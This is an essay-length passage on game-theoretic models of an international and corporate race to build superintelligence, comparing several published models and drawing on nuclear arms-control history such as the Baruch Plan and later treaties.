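A state that holds back while the other builds will either be dominated or share in the disaster:

S = −(1 − p)W − p|D|

Building against a rival who builds is always better than holding back, because P is higher than S by (1 − p)W. Building against a rival who holds back pays only if T is above 0, which means that (1 − p)W must be larger than p|D|. Rearranging this gives

p < W/(W + |D|)

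Below that value of p, the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, R overtakes T, and they are in a stag hunt. (If p were exactly 1, the game would be harmony.) If the disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the crossover is at 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the crossover is at 10%, because nine chances of gaining W then exactly balance one chance of losing 9W. With W set at 10, the payoffs look like this:

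| Cost of disaster | Chance of disaster | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 6 | 0 | −2 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10 | 60% | −2 | 0 | −6 | −10 | Stag hunt |
| 90 | 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 90 | 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | Stag hunt |

The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who describes himself as about as far from a believer in AI safety as possible. Ash argued earlier in 2026 that nuclear deterrence has no lesson for AI. A country can build nuclear weapons and keep the peace by threatening to use them, without ever doing so. But those who fear very advanced AI believe that "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." A country that holds back therefore cannot retaliate, and if the other side builds the system in secret and keeps control of it, the other side wins. Ash concludes that restraint makes no sense unless the chance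 of doom is "well north of 50%".

But 50% is the right figure only for someone who thinks human extinction would be no worse than winning would be good. The harm from losing, which worries Ash most, doesn't appear in the crossover formula if we let it differ from W, because a state deciding whether to build while its rival holds back isn't at risk of losing. So that harm, however great, can't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

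I think the reply is correct about the formula, but Ash still has a point. A side that refrains from firing nuclear missiles still has them and can survive having misjudged its enemy, while a side that refrains from building superintelligence has no such protection. Mutual restraint is still an equilibrium when S is very low, but each side needs more trust in the other before it will risk holding back.

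Other assumptions matter more. If losing hurts less than winning helps, because the rival's dominance would be tolerable, then at low enough values of p both sides prefer a race to mutual restraint, and the game becomes deadlock. The post also uses the same p for a lone builder and for two racers. If instead a lone builder can be careful and faces a 5% risk, while racers face 20%, then with a disaster valued at −90, T is 5, R is 0, S is −14 and P is −18, and the game is chicken. Each side would give way if it were sure that the other wouldn't, so each has a reason to look reckless. Jervis lists the usual tactics in this game, such as making commitments that are hard to undo and pretending not to understand the situation. A greater shared danger can therefore encourage bluffing as well as restraint.

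### When one side is ahead

Real rivals are seldom evenly matched. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. They vary four things: the capability gap between the states, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and technological uncertainty. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The cost of losing control is measured against the value of a safe win, which is set at 1. Technological uncertainty weakens the link between being ahead and winning.

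In Roussel and colleagues' model, racing makes a state faster but carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if that state wins, while pausing carries none. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. The median forecast for human extinction was often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of some 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and in an older survey the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. The 15% falls among these numbers but doesn't follow from any of them. The model also depends on the difference in risk between racing and pausing, which the surveys didn't ask about.

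The paper's four "worlds" include Preemption, where both states race because they fear the rival's victory more than the catastrophe; Trust, where each will pause if the other does, as in a stag hunt; and Safe Harmony, where catastrophe looks so bad that both pause. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that Preemption gives way to Trust when a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Safe Harmony starts at about 8.9 times. Doubling the uncertainty, or cutting the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7, lowers the first threshold to about 0.8.

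At a 15% risk, the simpler crossover formula requires a disaster about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. The gap between the two models is smaller than it looks because they use different zero points. Roussel and colleagues assign zero to being beaten, whereas the August post assigns it to a world in which nobody builds. On the post's scale, their 1.6 becomes about 4.2.

In the remaining world, Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states followed the same policy, and that catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard has little to lose by gambling, since it has only a 12% chance of winning if both pause. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance rises to 38%, and its expected payoff rises from 0.12 to 0.21 even after allowing for the risk of catastrophe. The leader still has a 62% chance of winning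 safely, and racing would endanger that likely win, so it does better to pause. In this example, the laggard would pause too only if it thought catastrophe was at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

Oddly, though, one of the two states in the model always reaches superintelligence, even if both pause, and in that case it arrives without danger. A "pause" here is closer to careful development than to a halt. A laggard that pauses in a winner-takes-all contest is therefore agreeing that a rival that has taken proper precautions will usually dominate it, and few governments would sign such a deal. A real halt would leave the laggard independent, so it might be more willing to agree to one.

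Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are coming to see losing control as more harmful, which would move the world towards Trust. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and public worry doesn't prove that leaders have changed their estimates. The paper also leaves out the money that AI earns along the way. According to the paper, Abraham, Kavner and Moon do allow for such returns in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. These returns give a state something to lose from a pause even if its rival pauses too.

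### What do states want from winning?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, and they do so without estimating p. They start from two assumptions that the case for racing also depends on. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

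If both are true, racing is very dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its power to retaliate may bomb the data centres before the project is finished. Weak security would let spies steal the work and erase the lead, but strong security would give the rival more reason to attack. The system would also be harder to control, because only extremely fast progress could open up a decisive lead, and fast progress leaves little time to learn how to manage the result. Finally, the handful of people who controlled such a system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. That would make a coup much easier, so an American victory could end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

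Katzke and Futerman illustrate the game with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 each for a mutual race and 0 for being left behind. (Their printed table gives this game only if the column player's payoff comes first.) A country might still race if it doubted its rival's restraint. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own system, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will build, because 10% is less than 20%. But if it could be sure that China was holding back, it would have no reason to build. They conclude that even imperfect ways of checking could be enough.

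The crossover formula helps explain why they need no figure for p. A state that wants only to survive gains nothing by dominating a neighbour that would never attack. W is then close to zero, and the crossover is too, so almost any risk of disaster makes the game a stag hunt.

Their argument therefore depends on what states hope to gain. Some people who favour a race want more than survival. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as hoping that democracies will use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Even a purely defensive state may put a high value on winning if it doubts that peace will last. Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a rival that is content today may not be content in twenty years. Unlike a treaty, dominance would remove that risk permanently. I find this the hardest objection to answer, because it means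 that fear alone can give a state a large W.

### What the rivals believe

All these calculations use payoffs that somebody has written down, but governments act on the payoffs they perceive, and they can overlook possible outcomes. A 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards the Persian–Afghan border compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. It recommended building, and Jervis notes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

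Rivals can also misread each other. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, surveyed members of the US Senate and people standing in for the Soviet elite, and proposed that the superpowers were in a "perceptual dilemma", in which each side most wanted both to disarm but believed that the other most wanted to arm alone. The stand-ins' answers are weak evidence of what Soviet leaders wanted. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, later accepted that the two countries' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, though newer evidence suggested otherwise.

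The distinction matters because it changes what a peaceful gesture can achieve. A follow-up paper, also titled *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1987), describes a laboratory experiment in which people played one of the two games against an opponent who either kept to the status quo or made disarmament initiatives. Both games stayed competitive when the opponent kept to the status quo. The initiatives led to significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma, as one would expect if players in the perceptual dilemma had been defecting out of mistaken fear.

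Rivals may also disagree about p. Suppose a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, so the crossover is at 10%. One government puts the risk at 20% and would hold back if the other did. The other puts it at 2% and will build regardless. Once the cautious government realises this, it builds too, since by its own estimate it expects to lose 18 in a mutual race and 26 if left behind. One optimistic government is therefore enough to start a race that the other considers terribly dangerous. The cautious government has a strong motive to share its evidence, but its rival may not believe it, because a government that was merely behind and wanted its rival to slow down would make the same claims.

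A third rival makes cooperation harder. Zagare models a three-state prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 1 if all hold back and 0 if all arm. If two hold back and the third arms, the two get ⅓ each. That is better for them than if all three arm, but either could double its payoff to ⅔ by arming too. In laboratory experiments, people cooperate less in groups of three than in pairs. Zagare finds narrow conditions in which two states can keep cooperating and draw in the third, and thinks that Britain and the United States did something like this with Japan at the Washington naval conference of 1921.

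The games also have only one round. Jervis observes that if a prisoner's dilemma repeats indefinitely, each side can punish cheating later, and cooperation becomes possible much as in a stag hunt. This applies to two navies that add a few ships each year, but not to two states that both expect the first superintelligence to settle everything, though those states may have many smaller dealings before then.

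Finally, leaders may not weigh extinction as the formulas require. In the comments under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a reader pointed out that superintelligence might let today's leaders live more or less forever, while without it they will die of old age. To someone who thinks this way, winning could be at least as good as disaster would be bad. The post's author replied that most people in government aren't thinking about life extension, though the heads of AI companies may be. Politicians have other private stakes. Roussel and colleagues mention that the American election cycle rewards decisions that help a party within four years, whatever they do to the country later. Two leaders could agree that the risk of disaster is 20% and still be in different games, if one thinks extinction is nine times as bad as victory is good and the other thinks the two are about equal in size.

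## How does racing change the chance of disaster?

The games so far gave each rival a yes-or-no choice. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, for instance, a state that races and wins always runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. But real developers also decide how careful to be, and care takes time. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe note in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people during the Second World War, as the US military shifted rapidly from biplanes to jets. More testing and slower training would presumably have saved some of them, but the aircraft would have reached the front later. Several formal models describe how rivals handle this trade-off between speed and safety when an accident would harm all of them.

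### Cutting corners to finish first

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race to build the first powerful AI, though they say the model also fits other races in which coming first brings a large advantage. Each of n teams has a fixed capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the technology first, succeeding with probability s and causing a disaster with probability 1 − s.

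Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, for a score of 0.4. A less capable team, at 0.7, can beat it by cutting safety to 0.2, which gives a score of 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 80%.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The higher the maximum capability, µ, the more capability matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which seldom makes up for a lack of capability if µ is 4 but often does if µ is 0.5.

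What the teams choose depends on what they know. Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own, because nobody can tell yet how hard the problem is. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, instead of watching a rival succeed, is worth s × e to it. But if it was going to win anyway, it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n on average. The gain and the cost balance when se/µ = 1/n, so

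s = µ/(en)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. For two bitter enemies (e = 1) with µ = 1, s is 0.5, so a disaster is as likely as not.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a limit of 1, so the least capable teams take the most risk.

If every team has full information, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. When the leader sets its safety at s, the runner-up can overtake by setting its own just below s − Δ, which would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. The leader can therefore raise s to Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.6. The runner-up would get 0.3 either way, so it stays behind.

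Armstrong and colleagues derive the total chance of disaster in each case. Their formulas give these results:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
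| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Reducing enmity between teams never raises the chance of disaster, and neither does making capability matter more relative to risk-taking. Adding teams usually does raise it. The exception is the small drop from 5% to 4%, which happens because teams that know only their own capability take risks when it is low, and the most capable of five teams is rarely that weak.

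Surprisingly, more information can increase the risk. Two bitter enemies with µ = 4 are safe if they know nothing about either team's capability, but face a 23% risk if they know both. With full knowledge, the winner cuts corners on safety whenever its closest rival is near, which happens fairly often. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner cuts corners only when that capability is low, which means every other team must be weak too. In the last two rows, though, where capability matters less and enmity is moderate, full knowledge is safer than each team knowing only about itself.

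### When luck also decides the winner

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins, even by a hair, so a close rival is extremely threatening. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, kept most of the model but limited it to two states and added luck. A state whose score is higher than its rival's by d now wins with probability

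1/(1 + exp(−md))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 73% of the time if m is 5 and 98% of the time if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the luck disappears and the earlier model returns.

Luck usually makes the race safer, because cutting corners does less to help a state win. It can also reverse the finding that full knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, this happens when m is below about 6, where luck matters more. Two states that can see they are evenly matched then know that a small advantage won't decide the race, so both become much more careful. States that know only their own capability adjust less. The weak ones keep taking risks, and with more luck involved they sometimes win.

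Openness doesn't always do much harm in decisive races either. When luck plays no part, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% in this example, whether or not the states know each other's capability. If µ were 4, full knowledge would raise the risk from 8% to 21%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser's tests can cause the disaster too, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own care, and both take less. Take two bitter enemies who know nobody's capability and who would accept some risk if only the winner's precautions counted. If both sides' precautions count equally, they choose half as much safety. (This is the same public-good problem as with street lighting.)

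The paper illustrates the model with historical cases. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb, and they were working fast and in secret. That fits a race that became more decisive, but a world war had also begun, which could also explain the change. The paper treats the space race as a close public contest, since the United States hurried its satellite programme after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957 and put its own satellite in orbit by January. These cases were chosen to show how the model works, and most of the evidence is about speed and secrecy, with little about how many precautions anyone skipped.

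### Safer technology can raise the total risk

Stafford and colleagues show that making a technology safer can backfire when states are racing to deploy it. In their model, each of two states has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better, if it has one. The most powerful version offers the best chance of winning but carries the highest risk of disaster. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, while losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1. At level 3 the technology is perfectly safe, which gives states a reason to wait.

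In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. Each use of the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster. The table shows what happens as the most powerful version gets safer. Its totals for the whole race come from solving the model with the paper's settings.

| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Total chance of disaster |
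|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the most powerful one | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy the most powerful version at once | 17% |
| 6% | Both deploy the most powerful version at once | 6% |

Cutting the technology's risk from 25% to 16% makes it safer but also makes it worth using, which quadruples the total risk. Even a version with a 6% risk leaves the world slightly worse off than the 25% version, which nobody dared to use. These figures assume that the states settle on the safest equilibrium available to them, so the real result could be worse.

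Safety work is more likely to reduce the danger between bitter enemies, because they would deploy the powerful version whether or not it was made safer. Stafford and colleagues apply this reasoning to autonomous weapons, which they say the major military powers have held back from fielding for fear of horrific mistakes. A modest improvement might persuade governments that such weapons were safe enough. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes wait to share safety results until the improvement is large, or could work on a less powerful version that states might adopt instead. But somebody has to judge which case applies, and a wrong guess could mean withholding a discovery that would have saved lives.

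In the same model, a close race can be safer than a lopsided one. If enmity is high and even the less advanced technology has a decent chance of success, the laggard gambles on deploying what it has. If it caught up, it could do as well with a version it understood better, so the danger would fall. If enmity is lower, or the laggard's technology has little chance of success, the laggard waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. Roussel and colleagues' laggard gambled for a similar reason, since it had little to lose. In theory, an outside country could make the world safer by helping a laggard that would otherwise gamble to catch up, or by helping the leader get too far ahead to challenge. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading too much into this result and favor reducing enmity, which never raises the risk in their model.

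### Racing ahead of safety or keeping pace with it

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when rivals would slow down voluntarily. They wrote in September 2026, soon after Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow their work so that safety research could catch up. The rivals in the paper are two firms that care only about profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

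Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1, which it can change at any moment. Its capability is its total development so far. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant rate, g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time, at a rate called the hazard, λ, and would permanently end both firms' profits. A hazard of 0.05 a year means roughly a 5% chance of disaster in each year, if none has happened yet. Stopping development above the threshold doesn't remove the danger, which lasts until the threshold catches up.

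A firm's profit rises at a proportional rate α with each unit of its own capability and falls at a rate β with each unit of its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate r, because money later is worth less than money now.

Suppose both firms start level at the threshold. They can race at full speed, or they can pace, which means developing at speed g and staying exactly on the threshold. If they race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If they pace, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no hazard. A steady income that starts at 1, grows at one rate and is discounted at a higher one is worth 1 divided by the difference between the two rates. A constant hazard works just like extra discounting, since it is a chance of losing everything that comes later. The values are therefore

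Pacing = 1/(r − g(α − β))

Racing = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger than the one for racing. Cancelling r and rearranging gives

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth in profit that the firms give up by going slowly. With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.10, it is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 per unit of time. If that unit is a year, racing adds five percentage points to annual profit growth, so a hazard of 0.05 a year would cancel the benefit. If the hazard rises as the firms get further past the threshold, the rule uses the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.

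To complete the example, let α be 0.30, β be 0.20 and r be 0.15. The model then gives:

| Effective hazard per year | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14.3 | 10 | Only racing |
| 0.05 | 10 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 4 | 10 | Only pacing |

Below a hazard of 0.05, the firms are in deadlock, since both would rather race, but the danger can still be large. At a hazard of 0.04, racing firms have an even chance of disaster within about 17 years, and disaster is certain eventually if they never stop. The firms accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, they would switch from racing to pacing at a lower hazard.

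When the hazard is between 0.05 and 0.15, both firms are better off if both pace, but either pacing or racing can last, much as in a stag hunt. The upper limit is (1 − g)α. A firm with a small lead over a rival that will never slow down loses half a unit of capability, and so about 15% of its later profits, for each year it stays on the threshold instead of racing. In return, it avoids one year's hazard. If the hazard is below 0.15, the leader does better to race. Above 0.15, it gains by slowing for a while even though its rival won't, so perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium. The middle region has a width of (1 − g)β, so trust matters over a wider range of hazards when a rival's progress hurts a firm more.

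Even under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, firms race if capability is already far enough above the threshold. If they waited for safety to catch up, they would give up too much growth and remain in danger in the meantime. Firms that would have kept to the threshold from the start may therefore refuse to return to it.

Faster safety progress lets firms go faster safely, which makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two limits fall from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.06. But research that makes overstepping less deadly can have the opposite effect. If engineers cut the hazard from 0.06 to 0.04 while g stays at 0.5, pacing stops being an equilibrium, and firms that could have avoided all risk will race instead. Stafford and colleagues found another form of this effect.

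*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that making a catastrophe worse doesn't deter a race, because the catastrophe would hit every player and so cancels out of the comparison between racing and waiting. This is right for a firm whose equally advanced rival will continue regardless, since slowing down alone wouldn't remove the danger. But a worse catastrophe can deter a firm if its rival would slow down in response, or if the firm itself is ahead and creating the danger.

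### Does it help to know what the rival is doing?

In the middle region, firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race. Each firm keeps to the threshold as long as the other does, and if either stops, both race from then on. The threat works only if a firm finds out in time that its rival has cheated. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the rival can't see the capability, and it creates neither profit nor danger. A firm that cheats can build a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if both race afterwards.

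With the example's numbers and a constant hazard of 0.06 a year, pacing is possible only if the lag is about one year or less. The limit rises to about three years at a hazard of 0.08 and nearly ten at 0.12. At 0.15 or above, pacing is possible with any lag, and below 0.05 it is impossible however open the firms are. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

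Armstrong and colleagues seem to recommend the reverse because their model is about a different kind of knowledge. Their teams learn how able each rival is and then choose a safety level once, so they can't respond to cheating. They can use what they learn only to judge how hard they have to compete. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn how their rival is behaving and can change course, so each can make a promise that depends on what the other does. An inspector who confirmed that each side was below an agreed limit, without revealing how far below, might provide much of this benefit with less danger of starting a sprint between close rivals. It is less clear whether states would let such an inspector in, since inspections can also expose military secrets.

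Even knowing how rivals behave doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a firm that stops can never start again. If news of a stop travels slowly, the first firm to stop falls behind while the danger continues, so both may race until disaster is certain. Perfect and immediate monitoring rules this out if the hazard eventually outweighs the gain from going further.

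The effect of monitoring also depends on trust. In one version of that model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a fanatic that will never stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop immediately or race to the end. Better monitoring can then make things worse at first, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes safe again only when monitoring is fast enough.

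Sharing the technology itself could also slow a race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI companies that race through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months. If every company immediately published its findings on how to make AI more capable, they would slow to the same pace without a rule, because no company could get ahead and each would bear all the extra danger from its own research. Gan points out that real publication falls short of this, because companies keep some work private, release the rest late, and can't stop foreign rivals from reading it. Stafford and colleagues add that openness could turn a hopeless laggard into a capable one, and could tempt a leader to use its advantage before losing it.

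So whether openness helps depends on what rivals learn and whether they can still react. The case for openness is strongest when each side can quickly see that the other is holding back. It is weakest when rivals learn only that they are about even in a race that the smallest lead will decide.

### What the models leave out

None of these models includes war or theft. A state that expects to lose could bomb its rival's laboratories instead of cutting its own precautions, and with greater openness it would know where and when to strike. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that spying probably gave the Soviet Union the bomb a year or two sooner, but states in their model can't steal anything. If they could, a rival might get the leading state's safety work along with everything else, which could be good or bad.

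The models mostly leave out domestic politics. They treat each rival as a single decision-maker with fixed aims, while a real government has elections, ministries that disagree and companies that want contracts. Emery-Xu and colleagues do allow leaders to differ in how much they mind a disaster, and find that a careful state becomes less careful when its rival is careless.

Most of the detailed results are for two players, though Stafford and colleagues report that theirs also hold with more. In Gan's model, adding companies makes each one race harder if the industry's total danger at a given level of research stays the same. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety towards speed. They also find that if the market is large enough, firms will race to build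 human-level AI even when reaching it has a negative expected value. But the firms in these models are identical or nearly identical. A race among the United States, China and a dozen smaller countries with different fears could go differently, and one country's restraint might matter little. In Gan's model, when one company alone adopts the safer pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way.

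The players also know how dangerous the technology is, but real governments and companies do not. If they disagree about the danger, one optimistic rival can be enough to start a race, as in the simpler games, and openness about capabilities wouldn't settle the disagreement.

The percentages in all these models follow from inputs that the modelers chose. Gan takes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says that it is not an estimate. Nobody has measured the enmity between two governments on a scale from 0 to 1, or how fast society's ability to handle AI is rising. The models can still disprove a claim such as "safer technology always lowers the risk", because that takes only one counterexample. But a government can't use them to find out how likely a disaster is, or which row of a table describes its situation.

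## What does the nuclear record show?

Nuclear weapons are the only technology that could cause catastrophe and that rival states have owned for decades. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed giving up the bomb when there were only about ten in the world. They then built tens of thousands, agreed to limits, and dismantled most of the weapons. They never fought a nuclear war. People draw opposite lessons from this history.

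### A plan to stop the race before it began

In January 1946, the US Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how the world could control atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants, including Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb, and David Lilienthal, who headed a public power company. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), they rejected the simplest scheme, in which every country would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. The same mines and plants can supply power stations or bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what each government intended.

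*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and run the dangerous plants, leaving safer work to national governments and companies. Anyone else who mined uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever they said it was for. In Jervis's terms, the plan would have made preparations for attack easy to tell apart from peaceful work.

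According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation. It contained no automatic punishment, but if a country seized the plants on its soil, other countries would know at once and have time to respond before it had bombs.

Under the plan, the United States would have given up a lot. Barnard and colleagues expected the plan to hasten the end of the American monopoly, which they thought would disappear anyway. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten another country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. But the United States would have revealed its secrets in stages, with bomb design last, and the plan set no date for it to stop making bombs.

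President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," Baruch said on 14 June 1946 (quoted in Williams 2005). Baruch kept the international authority but added swift and certain punishment for violators. He also wanted to remove the great powers' veto over such punishment. The Soviet Union usually lost votes at the United Nations, so without a veto, America's friends could have voted to punish it, perhaps even by war.

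Baruch thought a law without penalties was worthless. Acheson thought the threat of penalties added nothing, because punishing a great power meant war, and governments would decide whether to fight when the time came, whatever they had signed.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then discuss how to check compliance, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs, so it would have had to disarm on trust. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its own programme while the Americans still had their bombs. Each government was asking the other to risk S, the payoff for holding back alone.

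The UN commission approved the American approach in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote did not settle the dispute. According to the essay *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, negotiations continued until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

A better American offer might still have failed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the failure "overdetermined", because the two governments had conflicting interests around the world and had grown more distrustful of each other since early 1945. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, and his spies were already supplying American designs. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway doubts that any American offer would have stopped him. Some American support for international control was also cynical, and by mid-1946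 Truman's administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement.

Holloway's doubt seems right, because even the milder plan would have let foreigners run the most important plants in one of the most secretive countries on earth. Some uncertainty remains, since Baruch's changes gave Stalin an easy reason to refuse and nobody tested the milder plan. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. The episode is a single case with an unusually suspicious partner, so it is poor evidence that such agreements can never work. It does more to show that rivals who both see the danger can still fail to agree on who should go first.

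### What the treaties limited

The number of nuclear warheads worldwide peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and had fallen to about 22,600 by 2010. In January 2026, it was 12,187, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) from SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. Several treaties covered parts of these arsenals, but none limited the total number of warheads worldwide.

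| Agreement | What it limited | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Possession, to the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967, which also promised to negotiate disarmament | The size of those five arsenals |
| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles on land and submarines, frozen for five years | Bombers, and the number of warheads on each missile |
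| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles, to two sites each (later one) with 100 interceptors per site | Offensive weapons |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, banned entirely | Missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft |
| START I, 1991 | Long-range forces, to 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Short-range weapons and warheads in storage |
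| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range forces, to 1,550 warheads and 700 missiles and bombers each | Short-range weapons and warheads in storage |

All the treaties except the NPT were between Washington and Moscow. SALT I shows that an arms race can shift to whatever a treaty doesn't limit. It limited launchers but not warheads, so both sides kept fitting several warheads to each missile, and the Soviet stockpile more than doubled between 1972 and 1986. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences, which reduced the need for extra warheads to get past them. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The INF Treaty went furthest, with the two countries destroying 2,692 missiles and letting each other's inspectors watch.

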